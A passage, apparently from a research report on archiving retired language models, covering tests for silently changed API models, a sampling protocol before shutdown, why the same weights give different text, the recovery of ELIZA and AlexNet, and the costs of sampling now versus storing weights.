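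*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) criticises several earlier drift studies for not stating how small a change they could have detected. Without this information, a finding of "no change" might only mean the test was too weak.

### Using saved outputs to test for a changed model

Someone with an archive of a model's replies can check whether an endpoint still serves that model. Replies vary even when the model stays the same, so the tester has to compare many old and new ones to see whether they differ more than expected by chance.

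Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only text. In its basic version, it works as follows:

1. Choose a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages and asked the model to continue them.
2. Collect about ten replies to each prompt from the old model and ten from the new one, with the same settings. They used temperature 1 and stopped each reply after 50 tokens.
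3. Take two replies to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token. Do this for pairs of old replies, pairs of new replies, and pairs with one of each.
4. Add the average for old pairs to the average for new pairs, then subtract twice the average for mixed pairs.
5. Shuffle all the replies into two random groups and calculate the score again. Repeat this many times to see what scores chance alone produces.
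6. Conclude that the models differ if fewer than 5% of the shuffled scores are as high as the real one.

Suppose two old replies match in 12 positions on average, two new replies also match in 12, and an old and a new reply match in 9. The score is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the model had not changed, all three averages would be about the same and the score would be close to zero.

In simulations, the researchers altered open-weight models in ways that a provider might, such as by quantising them (storing the weights less precisely to save memory). With ten replies per prompt, the test detected the change 77.4% of the time in the median case. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published, some by about as much as a completely different model would. Each test cost less than a dollar.

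Gao and colleagues could generate the reference replies for Llama themselves. Outsiders cannot do this for a closed model, but they can use earlier replies from the same API as the reference. An archive is therefore more useful if it has several replies to each prompt, because these show how much the old model's replies varied. AI Brown has only one reply per prompt at each temperature, so it cannot be used to measure that variation for this test.

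Subtle changes are harder to find. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell the text of quantised models from that of the originals, but the classifiers were right only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model what it was did not help either, because it might give its family name but not its exact version. When Cai and colleagues applied Gao's test to smaller quantised models, it detected the change less than 20% of the time, often at about its false-alarm rate. This is compatible with the 77.4%, which is a median across several kinds of change, some of them much larger.

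Log-probabilities reveal much smaller changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent endpoints the letter "x", asked for one token in return, and compared the average log-probabilities over time. In experiments with open-weight models, this method could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Gao's test.

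The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed any of the changes. The OpenAI result fits the company's statement that its API models are static, and it doesn't contradict Facchini's findings, because the monitoring ended in 2025. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach returned log-probabilities.

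The 2026 method by Chauvin and colleagues needs only the model's output text. They searched for very short prompts to which a model gave different first tokens on different runs, even at temperature 0. This happens when two tokens are almost tied as the most likely. A tiny change in the model can break the tie, after which the prompt produces only one of them.

If two tokens are equally likely, three replies will all be the same a quarter of the time by chance. The researchers therefore used up to five such prompts for each endpoint and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight changes. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect of requests for a Mistral model to a newer and larger one. The method is cheap, but a tester has to find prompts with tied tokens while the original model is still running. It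 also requires a very low temperature, which some of the newest APIs do not let users set.

None of these tests identifies the cause of a change, and passing one does not prove that a model is the same. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Gao's test to investigate companies that resell access to well-known models, warns that the test covers only the prompts in the sample. Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. If a model never changes, someone who runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

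### How to capture a model before it shuts down

The protocol below combines the strengths of these collections and avoids some of their gaps. Its numbers are a reasonable starting point for a small team, not an established standard.

1. **Name the model exactly.** Request a dated snapshot if there is one. With every response, save the model name you requested, the name that came back, the time, the platform and the API version.
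2. **Choose prompts for more than one purpose.** Include long texts to continue, ordinary questions, a few fixed conversations of several turns, and requests that the model might refuse. Reuse some prompts from AI Brown or the One-Word Census so that readers can compare the replies with those of other models.
3. **Collect both variety and repetition.** For example, send 500 different prompts once each, then choose 50 of them and collect 20 replies to each. The first group covers more subjects, and the second shows how much the answers vary.
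4. **Record the settings.** Use temperature 1 for the repeated prompts if the API allows it, and add a set at temperature 0. If the API has no temperature setting, use the default and note this. Save the system prompt, length limit, reasoning level and any tools.
5. **Spread the work over several days.** Mix the prompts in random order. Facchini sent requests in blocks, and the answers of one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, seemed to shift between the first and second half of a run. If you send all the stories on Monday and all the questions on Tuesday, you cannot separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the day.
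6. **Save everything from the first request.** Keep complete responses, log-probabilities where available, refusals, error messages and replies that were cut off. The researchers behind *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* began saving raw outputs partway through their study, so they had none for one of their eight ranked models when they later wanted to examine how its answers varied.
7. **Test the files before the shutdown date.** Ask someone else to open them and match ten replies to their prompts and settings. Then repeat some of the prompts, so that you can check whether the model changed while you were collecting.
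8. **Deposit the collection in a public repository.** Choose one that provides a permanent identifier. Include the raw files, a readable version, the scripts, a licence and a description of what is missing. Remove passwords and private information first, and check that you have the right to publish the texts you used as prompts.

If time is short, a collector should run the repeated prompts first, because 20 replies to each of 50 prompts can still serve as a reference for later tests. The collector can then add subjects while the model is still running.

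## If the weights are kept, can the same behaviour be produced again?

With the weights and the right supporting files, researchers can make a retired model behave much as it did when it was in service. Reproducing its exact words is harder because, even at temperature 0, a tiny rounding difference between two computers can change one token, and the text that follows then differs too.

### What weights offer that saved outputs do not

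Anyone who can run the weights can try new prompts and keep sampling for as long as they can pay for the computing. They can therefore look for a rare behaviour that no one had thought of when the model was retired. Few collectors would buy tens of thousands of replies before retirement just in case they contained such a behaviour.

With the weights, a researcher can also compute the probability of every token in the vocabulary, which sometimes makes sampling unnecessary. Multiplying the probabilities of a reply's tokens gives the probability of the whole reply. If a reply has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, its probability is one in ten billion. Such a reply would almost certainly never appear in a sample archive, but its probability can still be calculated from the weights. Asking the model for the probability is no substitute, because the answer may be wrong. Michaelov and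 colleagues point out that when a model is asked how probable its second-choice diagnosis is, the figure in its reply need not match the probability it actually assigned.

Finally, researchers can test whether a particular internal process causes a behaviour by recording the numbers inside the model as it runs, changing some of them and seeing whether the answer changes. They cannot do this with saved text alone.

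### What has to be kept with the weights

A file of weights does not run by itself. A useful weight archive also needs the following:

| Item | What it does | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Turns text into numbered tokens and back | The numbers stand for the wrong pieces of text, and the output is nonsense |
| Architecture code | Specifies how to combine the weights | Nobody can run the model, or a small mistake makes it perform worse |
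| Conversation format | Adds markers that separate the user's words from the model's | The prompt looks unlike those in training, and the answers may get worse |
| System prompt | Gives the provider's instructions | The model's tone and refusals change |
| Sampling settings | Control how the software chooses each token | The text becomes more or less varied or repetitive |
| Numerical precision | Sets how many digits the calculations keep | The text diverges, and very low precision can reduce quality |
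| Software versions | Carry out the calculations | The old code stops running, or a new version has different defaults |

A wrong setting is more dangerous than a missing tokenizer, which is obvious because the output makes no sense. With a wrong setting the output is still fluent, so a researcher may mistake a software fault for the model's own behaviour.

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, measured how large such faults can be by running open-weight models in six programs with the same weights, prompts and type of GPU. One model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems in the reference program but only 61.9% in Ollama, a popular program for running models on a personal computer.

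The researchers traced much of the gap to two defaults. Ollama added a start-of-text token, although they had already formatted the prompts and set the program not to change them. Removing the extra token raised the score by 7.4 percentage points. Ollama also penalised repetition, which is a handicap in calculations that have to repeat the same numbers. In a separate test, turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points. Someone who revived this model with the default settings would have concluded that it was much worse at mathematics than it was.

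The conversation format can also change a model's output. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that the standard format for Llama 3.2 normally puts a date in the system prompt, so the same question becomes a different prompt the next day. When their tests ran over two calendar days, this alone produced differences on up to 37.6% of the prompts. A historian who runs Llama 3.2 in 2050 should set the date to one from the period when people used it.

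The system prompt matters most for models that people knew as products. For example, ChatGPT's system prompt made GPT-3.5 Turbo refuse far more often in Milička and colleagues' collection. Only the provider of a closed model can be sure of having the right system prompt, filters and settings, so it needs to archive them with the weights. Even then, the archive would not restore the web pages that a model with a search tool could once read.

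The software that runs the model may age fastest. Pape and colleagues counted 200 programs and services for running language models in January 2026, and 44 had not changed their main code in six months. They recommend recording the program and its version, the exact model file, the precision, the hardware, the sampling settings, how conversations are formatted and any settings that speed up the calculation. It also helps to keep a container, a package that holds the program and the other software it needs.

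Many researchers do not keep this information. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 whose authors had run open-weight models themselves. About 63% of the 6,098 GitHub repositories linked from those papers listed the software their code required, some without exact versions.

### Why the same weights can give different text

The same weights and prompt often give different replies on different runs, even at temperature 0, which should make the reply the same every time. This happens because computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions.

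Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. The exact answer is 1,008.

- If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again.
- If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8. Then 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

This is close to what happens in a real model. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the answer is about 1.0078 if the machine adds the two small numbers first, and exactly 1 if it adds 0.0016 to 1 first.

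To score the possible next tokens, a GPU has to add up long lists of numbers. It works faster if it splits each list into parts, adds up the parts at the same time and then combines the results. The best way to split a list depends on the type of GPU and on the batch size, which is the number of requests it is processing together. Changing either can change the order of the additions and therefore the last digits of the scores.

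Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that hosted models give varying replies at temperature 0 mainly because the batch size varies. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which customers can't see or control. Repeating the same multiplication on the same GPU gives exactly the same result each time, which is evidence against the common explanation that replies vary because the GPU's parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order.

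Usually these differences have no effect, because one token is much more probable than the others. They matter when the top two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the first run gave " know" a probability of 49.75% and " have" 43.91%, so the model produced " know". In the second run, " have" was slightly more probable, at 46.65% to 46.64%. Every later token depends on the text so far, so one changed word can lead to a different sentence and then a different argument.

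Near-ties are rare at any one position, but a long reply has many positions. Cooper and colleagues found that the leading token was at most about 10% more likely than the runner-up at about 1% of positions. If rounding changes a token with probability *p*, the chance of at least one change in a reply of *L* tokens is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*. With *p* = 0.001, the chance is 10% for a reply of 100 tokens and 86% for one of 2,000. When Cooper and colleagues applied this formula with *p* estimated from their measurements, it typically predicted about one and a half times the real rate of divergence. The formula is rough, but it explains why replies with long chains of reasoning are the hardest to repeat.

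### How often do the texts diverge?

Thinking Machines Lab asked an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with a limit of 1,000 tokens. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All of them began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the researchers replaced the parts of the software whose results depended on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

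Yuan and colleagues also varied the hardware. They tested four models in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. When one reasoning model answered a set of 500 mathematics problems using BF16, its text differed between set-ups for more than 90% of the problems. With FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven significant digits, its text differed for only 2.2%.

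Later experiments found similar rates. Cooper and colleagues compared three generations of NVIDIA GPU, using three models and four sets of problems. Between 31% and 100% of the problems gave different text on at least two of the GPUs. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) kept the hardware the same and changed only the number format, from BF16 to FP16, another 16-bit format. Across six models, 49% to 100% of the prompts gave different text. They examined 59 such cases from one small model, and in 30 the two leading tokens had been exactly tied in BF16.

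Du and colleagues note that the program that loads a model often converts the weights to its default format, so two people can download the same file and run it at different precisions without realising.

These experiments used models much smaller than the best closed ones. The largest, Qwen3-235B, is bigger than GPT-3, but most of the others had 12 billion weights or fewer. The cause is general, though, and there is no obvious reason why larger models would be unaffected.

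### Can exact repetition be guaranteed?

The same behaviour can be produced again on a single type of machine. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) describes a system that ran Gemma 4 31B on one GPU with batch-invariant software, whose results do not depend on the batch size. The system sent 70 prompts repeatedly over two days, some of them about 130,000 tokens long, and each prompt produced exactly the same text every time, across 700 outputs in total. With batch invariance turned off, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts. The researchers could not use the feature with another model, Qwen3.8-27B.

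Providing the guarantee also slows the software down. In a test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab's method took 42 seconds for work that the ordinary software finished in 26. The guarantee also does not extend to other hardware. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) ran the same requests through the same small model on two related NVIDIA GPUs, using batch-invariant software, and about 58% of the replies in the main tests still differed.

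One way to get the same output from different GPUs is to calculate in FP32. This makes rounding errors much smaller, so they rarely change a token, but running a model entirely in FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues store the weights in BF16 and convert them to FP32 as needed. This uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and outputs diverged on fewer than 3.4% of the problems.

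Cooper and colleagues went further and made every GPU do the additions in the largest part of the calculation in the same order. The three GPUs then produced identical text in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and problem set, and differed on only one problem in the twelfth. This is promising for archives, but they tested only NVIDIA hardware and models of up to 8 billion weights, so it does not yet show that the method will work on GPUs from other manufacturers or on those made in 2050.

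These methods all make new runs agree with one another, but they cannot recover the exact reply that a customer received from an ordinary service in 2024. The provider added numbers in a different order, and probably nobody recorded which batch the request was in. The exact reply is available only if somebody saved it.

### Who needs the same text?

Most research does not need the exact same text again. If a model's replies vary anyway, a researcher usually wants to recover the distribution, meaning how likely each possible reply was. Two runs can come from almost the same distribution and share hardly any complete texts, just as two fair dice give different sequences of numbers.

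Several of the experiments compared the exact text with the result that the researchers cared about:

| Comparison | Exact text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues: BF16 and FP16, programming problems | Same on 26.2% | Same test outcome on 97.6% |
| *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*: ordinary software, repeated runs | Same on 12 of 70 prompts | Same label on 65 of 70 |
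| *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts*: two GPUs | Same in about 42% of replies | All nine rechecked conclusions held |
| Yuan and colleagues: 12 set-ups in BF16, 500 mathematics problems | Same on fewer than 10% | Accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1 point |

Individual answers are harder to reproduce than these averages. On one set of mathematics problems, Du and colleagues found that changing the number format changed whether one model's answer was correct for 19% of the prompts. Scores on small tests also vary more. The reasoning model whose accuracy varied by about 1 point on 500 problems varied by about 9 points on a test of 30.

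Sampling at a higher temperature does not remove the effect of rounding. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding shifts the probabilities themselves, mostly for tokens with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. But averaging over more answers makes scores more stable. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of the 30 problems, the reasoning model's average score had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six set-ups. With 64 answers, this fell to 0.4. One would expect this if rounding mostly changes which replies appear and has little effect on how good the model is.

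A missing setting is a more serious problem because averaging does not correct it. DeepSeek's model would have scored too low on average in Ollama with the repetition penalty on, however many times someone ran it. It is therefore more important for a weight archive to record the conversation format and sampling settings than to preserve the original GPUs.

A historian studying how a model wrote about marriage needs the distribution of its replies, as does a scientist repeating an average score or a job applicant trying to show that the model ranked women lower than men. The exact text matters when the dispute is about one reply. If the applicant wants to know whether the model wrote the rejection letter in the file, a new letter with similar wording is weak evidence.

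Even without reproducing the letter, an investigator can use the weights to check whether the model is likely to have written it, by running the letter through the model and calculating how likely each word was. If many of the words were very unlikely, the letter probably came from somewhere else or someone edited it. This works only with the right prompt and settings, and a letter that the model could plausibly have written may still have come from a similar model.

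Saved replies are also the best way to check that a revived model is the right one. A researcher can use Gao and colleagues' test to compare them with new replies to the same prompts. A provider that archives weights should therefore also keep several hundred replies from when the model was in service.

### Open weights can still become hard to get

Publishing a model's weights lets others keep a copy, but no one has to. Many researchers use a hosted copy of an open-weight model because it is easier than downloading the weights, and they then have the same problem as users of a closed model.

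On July 15, 2026, about five weeks after Dipankar Sarkar finished measurements for the study audited in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, the hosting company withdrew four of the eight open-weight models in his ranking. The retirement was deliberate, since the server returned a message with the date. Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs, so he could still repeat much of his analysis, but he could no longer run the study as designed.

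Only four of the original models were still available when he ran a second experiment with harder prompts, too few to test whether the ranking stayed the same. He also wanted to correct an earlier version of the study, which had said that models from two Chinese developers were inaccessible. He now suspected that his own program had stopped waiting after 60 seconds, but he could not confirm this on the hosted service because the models were gone.

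The largest models are hard to run even when their weights can be downloaded. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the withdrawn models, has 671 billion weights. Even at one byte each, they would take up 671 gigabytes, which is more than the 640 gigabytes of memory on eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. Users of a hosted copy also can't always be sure which weights it runs. Sarkar requested each model by name and could not verify which weights produced the responses.

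In *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (2026), two of 21 hosted open-weight models disappeared during the study, and the endpoint of a third stopped responding. The researchers chose a Qwen model for the service, although they rated deepseek-v4-flash more highly. They did so partly because all three research computing facilities offered a Qwen model and the service could switch to another provider.

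Weights can also disappear from public download sites. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove models, which makes copies harder to find but does not erase those that people already have. The report discusses removal as an obstacle to casual misuse, but it would also hinder a historian who had not made a copy in time.

Developers sometimes remove their own models. In April 2024, a Microsoft team published the weights of WizardLM-2 and took them down about a day later, explaining that it had missed a required test for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the weights and put copies back online. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens to models, but there is some indication for research code. Of the 6,098 GitHub repositories that Pape and colleagues examined, 460 were deleted, empty or contained only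 documentation.

Whether someone may share a saved copy depends on the licence. La Malfa and colleagues write that the MIT and Apache licences, which covered most models on Hugging Face in 2023, let users copy, change and redistribute the software. OpenRAIL, the type of licence used for BLOOM, also allows redistribution but forbids certain harmful uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to keep the same terms.

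To get the weights of Meta's first LLaMA models, users had to request them and accept a custom licence. Vicuna is a chatbot based on LLaMA, and to comply with that licence its developers at first published only the differences between their weights and Meta's. Someone who archived only those differences cannot run Vicuna without the original LLaMA weights.

Restrictions have become more common since then. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports increases in both models with custom licences and gated models, which users can download only after accepting conditions or giving information about themselves. Models with disclosed training data also fell from over 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. A model can run without that information, but later researchers will find it harder to explain its behaviour.

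Anyone who follows Michaelov and colleagues' advice to store a copy should keep the licence with it and record a checksum, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if any part of the file does. If the official download disappears, others can use the checksum to confirm that a surviving copy is genuine.

### Recovering ELIZA and AlexNet

No one has yet had to revive a large language model after decades, but people have recovered two older AI programs that the public knew mainly from descriptions and imitations.

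Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, usually considered the first chatbot, at MIT in the early 1960s. His 1966 paper described how it worked and included its most famous script, DOCTOR, which made the program respond like a psychotherapist, but it did not include the program's code. Other programmers wrote their own versions, first in Lisp and later in BASIC, and these became much better known than the original. Weizenbaum had written ELIZA in MAD-SLIP, which combined an early programming language with his own tools for handling lists. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) describes how people came to believe for about 50 years that he had written it in Lisp.

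In 2021, Jeff Shrager, who had written the BASIC version, and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found a nearly complete printout of the original code among Weizenbaum's papers. The program did not run until December 21, 2024. Text-recognition software could not read the faded printout accurately, so two members of the team typed in most of the roughly 2,600 lines by hand. The team ran the program on a restored version of MIT's 1960s operating system, which ran on an emulator, a program that imitates the IBM 7094 computer.

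Several small functions were missing. They found neither code nor documentation for one called LETTER, so they worked out from the rest of the program that it must sort characters into 14 categories, and wrote a replacement. When ELIZA finally started, it crashed after the first sentence a user typed, and they traced the fault to one missing character.

The recovered code showed that the program could edit its own scripts during a session, which the paper had mentioned in only one sentence. The code also lacked some features that the paper describes, including the ability to drop one keyword in a sentence and try another. The printout is therefore a different version from the one in the paper. The restored program is good evidence about an early ELIZA, but it cannot settle every question about the published version.

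The team had trouble checking their work because they had no sample conversation from the two early scripts attached to the printout. They used a corrected copy of the later DOCTOR script instead. Shrager and Crowley had found many previously unknown conversations with ELIZA in the archive, but Weizenbaum had edited many of them by hand. A future team reviving a language model would have the same trouble if its predecessors had kept the weights but no unedited outputs.

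AlexNet is a neural network that recognises what is in a photograph. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto in 2012, and its success persuaded most researchers in the field to use neural networks. According to eWeek's *Revolutionary Code in AI History is Now Open Source*, the versions already online were recreations based on the 2012 paper. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, announced on March 20, 2025 that the Computer History Museum in California and Google had released the original code.

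Historians can now read the program Krizhevsky wrote instead of relying on other people's interpretations of his paper. This matters because he reached the final result by trial and error, and a short paper can't record every choice he made. University of Toronto's *Neural network behind Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize to be preserved* recounts that he spent about a year adjusting the network's settings and retraining it on a computer with two NVIDIA cards.

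Source code would recover less of a language model than it did of ELIZA. ELIZA's behaviour came from its code and script, so those were enough to run it again. A neural network's behaviour also depends on its weights, and training a new network with the original code would probably produce different ones. With GPT-3's code but not its weights, researchers could learn how OpenAI built the model, but they could not run it.

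Weizenbaum's estate quickly gave the team permission to publish ELIZA's code. Permission for AlexNet took longer. Google owned the code, having bought the three researchers' company, and a team there worked with the museum for five years before the release.

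## When is it better to sample now, and when to wait?

Researchers should usually sample a closed model while it is running, because the outputs are cheap and they may not get another chance. They can more safely wait with an open-weight model, provided they have stored the weights. But waiting saves less money than reported falls in AI prices suggest, because much of the fall comes from newer models, which don't make an old one cheaper to run.

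### The rule and its two exceptions

Milička and colleagues sample closed models now and leave open-weight models until later, provided they can archive the weights in full. They expect energy to become cheaper and its environmental impact to fall.

Milička and colleagues made exceptions for Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. Both attracted wide public interest on release, and many people saw them as rivals to the best closed models, so the team wanted to study them alongside those models. Llama 3.1 405B was also the first freely available model of its size, and its base version was the largest base model available. The team sampled the instruction-tuned version too, to see what instruction tuning had changed. They chose DeepSeek-V3 also because it came from a Chinese company and its political and ethical leanings differed subtly from those of Western models.

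Neither exception had to do with a risk of losing the weights. The researchers wanted the texts for comparisons they could make straight away.

### What would it have cost to save GPT-3's outputs?

Sampling the original GPT-3 (davinci) with AI Brown's design would have been cheap. AI Brown has 500 English prompts of about 670 tokens each, with up to 1,400 tokens of output per prompt, so one set of texts at one temperature takes at most 500 × (670 + 1,400) = 1,035,000 tokens. That would have cost about $21 at davinci's final price, which OpenAI lists as $20 per million tokens. At the June 2020 price, which *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) gives as $60 per million, it would have cost $62.

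Larger collections would also have been affordable at the final price, unless the aim was to find very rare behaviour:

| Collection | Replies | Cost at $20 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 500 prompts at one temperature | 500 | $21 |
| 500 prompts at two temperatures | 1,000 | $41 |
| 500 prompts once each, plus 20 replies to each of 50 prompts | 1,500 | $62 |
| Enough for a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 behaviour | 29,956 | $1,240 |

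These figures don't include the labor of choosing the prompts, writing and testing the scripts, and checking the results. Milička and colleagues also cleaned the texts, ran software that labels the grammar of each word, and published the results in five formats. At an assumed $50 an hour, one eight-hour day costs $400, almost 20 times as much as the tokens. But much of this work is needed only once, so after the scripts are written, adding another model costs little more than its tokens.

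Current models can be more expensive. The same 500 prompts would cost up to $106 on GPT-6 Astra with the limit of 4,096 output tokens that Milička and colleagues used for newer models. Models that reason before answering can cost several times more because they generate more tokens. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 6,988 output tokens when open-weight models solved problems with reasoning turned on, compared with 717 in ordinary conversation without it.

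The GPT-3 collection would have used little energy. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) estimates that a model with 120 billion weights uses about 0.37 joules per output token and 0.45 per input token on modern GPUs, and that energy use rises in proportion to the number of weights. With GPT-3's 175 billion weights, the whole English set would have used about 0.17 kilowatt-hours. The real figure would have been higher because GPT-3 ran on older hardware and data centres also power equipment other than GPUs. Even ten times as much, 1.7 kilowatt-hours, is less than a 2-kilowatt heater uses in an hour.

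By the same method, generating all of AI Brown and AI Koditex would take roughly 35 kilowatt-hours if every model were as large as Llama 3.1 405B. That is a little more than an average American home uses in a day. Environmental impact is therefore a weak reason to postpone a collection of this size, though it matters more for projects that generate billions of tokens.

### Storing weights and keeping them ready to run

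Storing a model costs far less than keeping it ready to answer requests. The table below uses two bytes per weight and the rental price of an H100, an NVIDIA GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100's rental price at $2.95 an hour on November 28, 2026. The table also assumes that storage costs $1 per terabyte per month, roughly what large cloud companies have charged for their slowest archival storage.

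| | GPT-3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 350 GB | 810 GB |
| Storage for one year | $4.20 | $9.72 |
| H100s needed to hold the weights | 5 | 11 |
| Rental for one hour | $14.75 | $32.45 |
| Rental for one year | about $129,000 | about $284,000 |

On these figures, keeping GPT-3 ready for a year costs about 30,000 times as much as storing it. Even at twenty times the assumed storage price, storing it for a year would cost only $84. A careful archive would keep more than one copy, and a company would also have to pay for security.

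The rental figures are minimums, because a model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Providers often rent out H100s in servers of eight, so Llama 3.1 405B would probably need two servers, at about $413,000 a year.

However, a researcher can load an archived model, generate the texts and then release the GPUs, rather than keep the model ready all year. At an assumed 200 tokens a second across all replies, GPT-3 would take about an hour to write the 700,000 output tokens in the English set. Renting the GPUs would cost about $15, plus the charge for the time it takes to load the model. If somebody released GPT-3's weights today, regenerating the collection would save only a few dollars compared with OpenAI's old price, and setting up the software could easily cost more than that.

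### Does an old model become cheaper to run?

Reports of falling AI prices often compare different models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* describes a 600-fold fall, from $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. Gemini is better value for answering questions, but it cannot produce GPT-3's text. The price of GPT-3 itself fell only threefold, to $20, before OpenAI shut it down.

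In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that, among the models offering the best value, the cost of reaching a given score on difficult tests fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They attributed a factor of about three to "algorithmic progress", a broad category that includes better training data and more efficient designs. Neither can make an old model cheaper to run without turning it into a different model. The category may also include better software for running models, which could lower the cost of running an old one.

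They also used an estimate that hardware costs for the same performance fall by 30% a year, and this does apply to old models. If that continued for five years, the $21 collection would cost about $3.50. (The title of their source gives the 30% as a yearly rise in performance per dollar. That would be a 23% fall in cost, and the collection would cost about $5.60.)

Energy measurements also show which improvements can help an old model. Chung and colleagues measured the energy use of 46 AI models on the H100 GPU and its successor, the B200. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) compared the energy use of four programs for running language models.

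| Change | Effect on energy per token | Does it help an old model? |
|---|---|---|
| B200 instead of H100 | Median 35% lower | Yes |
| More efficient software | 25–40% lower | Yes |
| Larger batches of requests | Up to 3–5 times lower | Yes, without waiting |
| A new model that uses only some of its weights for each token | 3.56 times lower in one comparison | No |

The last row compares two Qwen 3 models with about 30 billion weights each, one that uses all of them for every token and one that uses only about 3 billion. GPT-3 used all its weights for every token, and an archivist cannot change that while keeping the same model.

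Depending on the model and task, the B200 used anywhere from 82% less energy than the H100 to 53% more. It lost its advantage in some cases where replies had to be very fast, which matters little to someone building an archive. Gains may be larger on other equipment. For models that run on personal computers and similar devices, *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) attributes a 5.9-fold improvement in accuracy per joule over 16 months to better chips and about a threefold improvement to better models.

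Waiting for newer hardware saves very little money on a small collection. SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B · Performance per Dollar* estimates that a million tokens from this older open-weight model cost $0.22 on an H100 and $0.07 on a B200, at a moderate speed and with the weights stored less precisely than usual. Waiting one hardware generation would therefore save about 15 cents on the English set. These estimates are for a large company that owns its GPUs. At late-November rental prices of $2.95 for an H100 and $9.52 for a B200, the B200 would be only about 30% cheaper per token.

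Waiting a few months may not save any money. The rental price of the H100 rose by 22% in a month to $3.28 an hour in early September 2026, even though the chip came out in 2022 (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, in the Korean outlet iNews24). 정 linked the rise to a shortage of newer chips. In the last week of November, the price of the H200, a version with more memory, rose by 14.7%.

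The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, however, described a sudden excess of supply around the same time. Reported prices also depend on what is measured. In mid-October, an index of transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

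Gundlach and colleagues noticed that the lowest available price for some hosted open-weight models rose over time, generally because cheap platforms had dropped them. Closed models almost always kept the same price in their data, so waiting to sample one is unlikely to save money and risks the model being retired first.

### Weighing the risk against the saving

A simple formula shows how likely a model's survival must be to justify waiting. Let *v* be the value of the outputs to the collector, *c₀* the cost of sampling now, *c₁* the cost of generating the outputs later, and *q* the probability that someone can still run the model then. Sampling now is worth *v* − *c₀*. Waiting is worth *q*(*v* − *c₁*) on average, since the collector gets the outputs and pays for them only if the model still runs. Sampling now is therefore better if

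(1 − *q*)*v* > *c₀* − *qc₁*.

The left side is the expected loss if the model disappears, and the right side is the expected saving from waiting.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the outputs are worth $500 and cost $50 to sample now or $5 to sample later. Waiting is better only if *q* is above 450/495, or about 0.91.

| Chance that the model can still be run | Value of sampling now | Expected value of waiting |
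|---|---|---|
| 10% | $450 | $49.50 |
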